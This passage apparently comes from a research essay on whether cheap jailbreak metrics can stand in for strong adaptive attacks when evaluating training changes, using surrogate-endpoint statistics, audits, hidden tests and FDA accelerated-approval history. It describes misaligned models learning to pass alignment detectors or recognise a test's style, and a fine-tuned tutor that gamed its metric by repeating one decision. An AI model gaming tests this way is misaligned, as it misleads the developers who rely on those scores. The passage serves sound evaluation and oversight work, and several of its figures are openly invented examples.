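A line can fit past data well and still predict badly. Manyara and colleagues consider it essential to check predictions on trials left out of the fit, and also suggest using trials published later. For jailbreak metrics, leaving out one change at a time would test predictions for familiar training methods, while leaving out a whole class of changes would test predictions for a new method.

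For the eight invented training changes from earlier, a line fitted to only the four adversarial changes predicts that the four refusal changes will lower Y by about 18 points on average. They actually lowered it by an average of 6.5 points.

Schultzberg proposes regressing the actual effects on the predicted ones. Perfect predictions would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. For the refusal changes, the slope is 0.86 and the intercept is −8.9, so the predictions are roughly right about the relative sizes of the effects but too optimistic about all of them.

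With five classes, a developer could run this test only five times, and success would not guarantee anything about a sixth class. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which studies language models as stand-ins for human participants, argues that past data can show that a surrogate's assumptions fail but can never confirm them for a truly novel treatment. The evidence for a surrogate is therefore weakest for novel treatments, where it would be most useful.

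### Changes made without the metric, selected by it and trained on it

All of this evidence could validate S for changes that developers made without looking at S, but S could still fail once they optimize it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) makes this point about driving software, where a score that separates good from bad behavior in existing outputs may not do so in outputs optimized for that score.

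*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that training on a test is much worse than selecting by it. In its example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one with the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 100 models, each from a different idea, and discards those that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass, the chance stays at about 10%.

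The 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% is a judgment about how training behaves. In practice, developers also read a score, adjust the training recipe and try again, which falls somewhere between selecting and training. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial proxies for alignment, and that some proxies are better used in training while others are better held out.

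Training on a metric can raise a model's score while human ratings of its work fall, as happened in an experiment with AI tutors. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) built a metric that scores how well each teaching decision suits the student, from −1 to 1. They used it to find a leading model's weakest lessons, then fine-tuned an open model to do better on those cases. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who did not know which model produced which lesson, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

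The metric scored each decision separately and averaged the scores, so a tutor could maximize it by repeating the single best decision. The fine-tuned model did this in every case. The educators noticed the repetition, which the metric could not detect.

Ratings of unmodified lessons stayed the same, so the educators had not become stricter. The researchers also had lessons from the open model before fine-tuning, which ruled out the switch of models as the cause. A jailbreak study should include both controls.

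The proposed study would create three groups of models from the same starting model, with the same training methods and similar amounts of computing:

1. In the blind group, nobody looks at S until training is over.
2. In the selected group, the developer produces ten candidates for each final model and keeps the one with the lowest S.
3. In the trained group, the prompts and judge behind S supply the training signal.

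The developer would then measure S again on new requests for every model, because the lowest score among ten candidates is usually partly luck and a trained model may have memorized its prompts. The developer would also check that training on S lowered it at all, since training on a measure doesn't always improve it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained models on measures of whether their written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Preference optimization improved the measure it trained on in 29 of 30 configurations, and supervised fine-tuning did so in 26.

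The predictions for the other two groups come from the relation in the blind group. The figures below are invented, and their predictions use the earlier line for adversarial training.

| Group | Fall in S, new requests | Predicted fall in Y | Actual fall in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 8 points | 18 points | 18 points |
| Selected | 12 points | 25 points | 23 points |
| Trained | 16 points | 33 points | 9 points |

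With these results, the developer could keep using S to choose between models but should not train on it. The trained group had the best S and the smallest improvement in Y. Because S also fell on new requests, memorized prompts would not explain the gap. The models might instead have learned to recognize the test's general style.

This comparison needs fewer models than a full validation. If the differences between actual and predicted falls in Y have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, as in the earlier example, 30 models per group would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. A developer with a limited budget should probably run this comparison first, since a clear failure in the trained group would rule out the most tempting use of the metric.

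### Results that would support, limit or refute validity

The developer should also write down in advance what each outcome would mean.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Predictions hold in all three groups and for classes left out of the fit | S can guide training with these methods, against this attacker |
| Predictions hold in the blind and selected groups but fail in the trained group | S can help choose between models but should stay out of training |
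| Predictions hold within each class but fail for a class left out of the fit | Each new training method needs its own strong tests |
| S predicts Y only when the classes are combined | S shows which kind of training a model had, not how well it worked |
| In the blind group, the interval for R² is narrow and close to zero | S is not a valid proxy for the effects of training |
| The interval for R² runs from near 0 to near 1 | The study was too small to decide |

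The bottom two rows are easy to confuse. A small study doesn't establish whether the metric is valid, even if it reports a high R² or finds no significant relation.

### How many changes, and at what cost

To approve changes on S alone, a developer has to know the surrogate threshold effect accurately. Schultzberg simulated how often a threshold estimated from past data goes wrong. He aimed to keep false approvals, meaning changes that pass the threshold but bring no benefit, below 5% of all approvals. The simulations used a true R² of 0.6 and 1,000 datasets of each size.

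| Past interventions | Average false-approval rate | Datasets that exceeded 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

A developer has only one dataset, and the threshold it produces could be too lenient even though the average rates look safe. With 100 interventions, the chance of this is one in five, and the worst simulated dataset had a false-approval rate of 16.8%. Aiming for a stricter rate, such as 3%, would leave some margin.

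These simulations also assume that all interventions follow one regular pattern. In another simulation, one intervention in five came from a hidden group in which the evaluation predicted the outcome poorly. Schultzberg's method estimated the overall R² as 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33, but 26% of approvals were false, against a target of 10%.

The strong attacks account for a large part of the compute. Beyer and colleagues' six attacks together take 1,731 seconds per request, so running them on 300 requests takes about 144 H100-hours per model, or about 14,400 for 100 interventions. A cluster of 64 H100s would finish in a little over nine days. Four classes of 100 interventions would take about 57,700 H100-hours, and using three seeds for every intervention would triple that. Training the models would take additional compute, and larger models would make every step slower.

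Human labels could be harder to get than computing time. Labeling 100 answers per model on each of the two tests would take 20,000 labels for 100 models, three times as many as *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected.

Testing more models on fewer requests would use the attack budget better. In the eight-change example, sampling error made up about 5% of the variance in the Y effects with 300 requests per model. With 100 requests, it would make up about 14%, which the developer can correct for, and the same budget would cover 300 interventions instead of 100. This stops being worthwhile when training another model costs more than attacking it.

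### Errors from a shared base model

Schultzberg's calculations assume that measurement errors in different interventions are independent. They aren't if the developer compares every trained model with the same measurement of one base model:

measured effect = true effect + error in the trained model's score − error in the base model's score

The last term is identical for every intervention, so it shifts all the measured effects by the same amount.

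Testing more interventions doesn't remove the error in the base model's score. With a Y of 80% and 300 requests, each model's score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Averaging over 100 trained models shrinks their error to about 0.2 points, but the base model's error stays at 2.3. If Y falls by two points for each one-point fall in S, a 2.3-point error in Y moves the threshold by more than one point of S.

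A shared base model also biases the usual correction for noise. The standard error of each effect includes the base model's error, but that error shifts every effect equally, so it doesn't add to the spread between interventions. A developer who subtracts the full error variance removes too much and gets too high an R². The remedy is to subtract only the error variance of the trained models' scores and to measure the base model far more thoroughly than the rest. Using several base models would also help, if the developer analyzes each one separately before combining the results.

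### Auditing the changes that pass

Suppose the metric passes, and the developer begins to approve changes that greatly reduce S without running the strong attacks. The developer then no longer measures Y for approved changes. Schultzberg proves that data from the remaining changes are compatible with any failure rate among the approved ones.

His remedy is to run the full test on a random share of the approved changes. He simulated a developer who considers 150 changes per period and wants at most 10% of approvals to be false. From the seventh period on, gains on the evaluation beyond 2 points were associated with worse outcomes instead of better ones, as could happen if developers began to exploit it.

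Without audits, the developer kept approving about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them brought no benefit. Monitoring the changes that still got a full test revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the developer audited 40% of approved changes, the audits revealed it in 96% of runs, typically after three and a half periods. Stopping approvals at that point cut false approvals from 59 to 23 per run, while using the audits only to update the threshold left 31.

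The audited changes have to be a random sample. A developer can also test changes that look suspicious, but should analyze those results separately, because they don't show how often ordinary approvals fail. The sample also has to be fairly large. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of approvals are false, the developer would need 59 audits in a row without a failure, even if every audit were perfectly accurate.

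Audits make up a small part of the testing. In Schultzberg's example, an R² of 0.6 lets the developer approve or reject only about a fifth of changes using the cheap metric alone. Of 150 changes, about 120 would still need the strong attacks, and audits would add about eight, so the developer would avoid roughly 20 strong tests. With an R² of 0.9, the developer could decide 43% of changes using the metric alone.

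A developer could save more by using S only to choose which checkpoints get the strong test, such as five of fifty. If every model still gets that test before release, the main risk of a bad proxy is that the developer misses a better checkpoint. Occasionally running the strong test on a rejected checkpoint would show how often that happens.

### What happened with accelerated drug approval

Under accelerated approval, the FDA allows a drug for a serious condition onto the market because of its effect on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the agency granted 278 such approvals between 1992 and 2021, and that half became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. The program brought early HIV drugs and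 the leukemia drug imatinib to patients sooner.

The confirmatory trials often ran late. In 2022, federal inspectors looked at 104 drugs with incomplete trials and found that the trials for 35 were behind schedule. This happens partly because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug without it. Similarly, a developer who has already released a model has less reason to pay for a test that might force its withdrawal.

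Since Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in late 2022, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, companies have to report progress every 180 days instead of every year, and the agency can withdraw drugs faster. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) is a draft guidance on the first of these changes. Kaltenboeck and colleagues list the agency's criteria for a trial to count as under way as a realistic completion date, evidence of progress, and the start of enrollment. RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA will not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible.

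The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since. The increase began before the new law, so the law can't fully explain it. The average time to withdraw a cancer approval fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024.

Full approval doesn't always mean a drug helped patients live longer or better. A third of the cancer drugs that got accelerated approval based on progression-free survival between 2013 and 2017, and later got full approval, had not been shown to improve either overall survival or quality of life. Some of the drugs' trials were too small, or let patients on the comparison treatment switch to the new drug, so this isn't proof that the drugs failed.

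The muscular dystrophy drug Exondys 51 shows why a threshold has to be firm. Patients with the disease lack the protein dystrophin, and key FDA staff thought a level of at least 10% of normal would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The FDA approved the drug in 2016 based on levels below 1% of normal. The company missed the deadline for confirmatory data but kept selling the drug.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviewees also saw it as a warning sign when a company seeks accelerated approval after its drug fails to earn full approval. The jailbreak equivalent would be a developer who runs the strong attacks, dislikes the results and reports the cheap metric instead.

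Developers have much less excuse than drug companies for delaying the strong test, because strong attacks take days rather than the years that drug trials take. A developer could schedule the strong test before approving a change based on S and agree in advance to reverse the change if it fails the test.

### Reporting that a result rests on a proxy

Readers of a robustness claim need to know whether it rests on a proxy. Readers of medical trials often can't tell how good a proxy is. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of trials from 2005 and 2006 in which only 37 of the 109 reports that used a surrogate, or proxy, as the main outcome discussed its validity. Another review, of cancer trials, found that for 52% of surrogates, treatment effects on the surrogate correlated only weakly with effects on survival.

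Their checklist, CONSORT-Surrogate, has 11 items for reports of such trials. Adapted to jailbreak metrics, the main ones would have a developer state:

- that the score is a proxy, and which attackers it stands in for
- why the developer did not report the strong attacks instead
- what evidence shows that the metric predicts the effects of this kind of training, or that there is none
- the smallest fall in S that predicts a fall in Y
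- whether the test could have missed harm, such as new weaknesses or needless refusals
- when the developer will run the strong attacks, and who can see the data

Jailbreak reports also need to state whether the developer only measured S, used it for selection, or trained on it. The checklist lacks this item, and without it a reader can't tell which evidence of validity applies.

Raman and colleagues propose documenting benchmarks for medical chatbots with BenchmarkCards. A benchmark's designers record its assumptions once, such as whether it uses single messages or whole conversations. Anyone relying on the benchmark then marks which assumptions hold in their own setting. A card for a jailbreak metric could record whether the attacker adapts, how many attempts the attacker has and whether the attacker has the model's weights.

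These documents make weak evidence visible but don't improve it. CONSORT-Surrogate doesn't require researchers to change how they run a trial, and a developer could fill in every item honestly and still have no evidence that the metric works.

### Hidden and rotating tests

Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training on its prompts. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts. They also withhold the models and instructions that make up their judge, because developers could otherwise tune a model to score well with it. Authorized auditors can inspect both. The current version still takes its underlying harmful requests from a public practice set, but the team plans to switch to a private one.

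Secrecy is hard to maintain even without bad intentions. Maple and colleagues discovered after running their tests that one of the eight models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped generate prompts for one attack and choose the attacks' settings. They judged that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade.

A developer can still optimize for a hidden test without seeing its prompts, by submitting twenty versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score. The organization running the test could limit the number of submissions or report only a grade instead of an exact score. For tests inside a company, a separate team could hold the prompts and count how often anyone asks for a score.

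Rotating the requests makes memorizing old ones less useful, but a model may then score better only because the new set is easier. Running the old and new versions of the model on the same fresh requests solves this problem. Neither secrecy nor rotation reveals a bypass, because the test still uses the same kinds of attack.

### Combining several proxies

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* also suggests that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good detector. In the post's example, a model that passes one test has a 50% chance of being aligned. Passing a second, equally accurate test raises that chance to 90% if the two tests make independent mistakes, but leaves it at 50% if they make the same mistakes.

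Cheap jailbreak tests are probably in between, especially if they share requests or a judge. The study above could measure this directly by checking whether two proxies overestimate the fall in Y for the same training changes. Schultzberg notes that his method extends to several scores combined into one index. But the developer must estimate a weight for each score, which takes more interventions. A model trained on the index may also improve mainly on whichever score is easiest to exploit.

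A developer can also train on some proxies and hold one back. If direct prompting and prefilling scores improve during training while a held-back embedding-space score stays the same, the developer should run the strong attacks before continuing. The held-back score would no longer be a useful check if the developer kept adjusting the training until that score improved too.

### Attackers who change faster than validation

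Attackers may have switched to new attacks by the time a developer finishes a study like this. This is a serious objection because the relation between S and Y depends on the attacks used to measure Y.

The computing for 100 models takes nine days on 64 processors, so it is probably not the main obstacle. Making the training changes and labeling the answers would take longer, but the developer has to make the changes only once. If the developer keeps all 100 trained models, testing a new automated attack requires only running it on them and labeling the answers. The developer can then check whether S, measured before the attack existed, predicts which changes help against it.

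The developer could rehearse this with past attacks by fitting the relation using only those published before a certain date, then testing it on later ones. If S had repeatedly failed to predict the results of the next year's attacks, the developer would know not to trust it for long. If it had usually succeeded, the developer would have some reason to rely on it between updates, though it could still fail on a new kind of attack.

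Skilled testers who study one specific defense are harder to include because they can't attack 100 models from scratch. They could attack a random sample of perhaps ten, which is too few to estimate a new threshold but enough to reveal a large failure, such as models with a very low S that testers break as easily as the base model. If they find such a failure, the developer should stop approving changes based on S until a new round of strong attacks shows whether S still predicts robustness at all.
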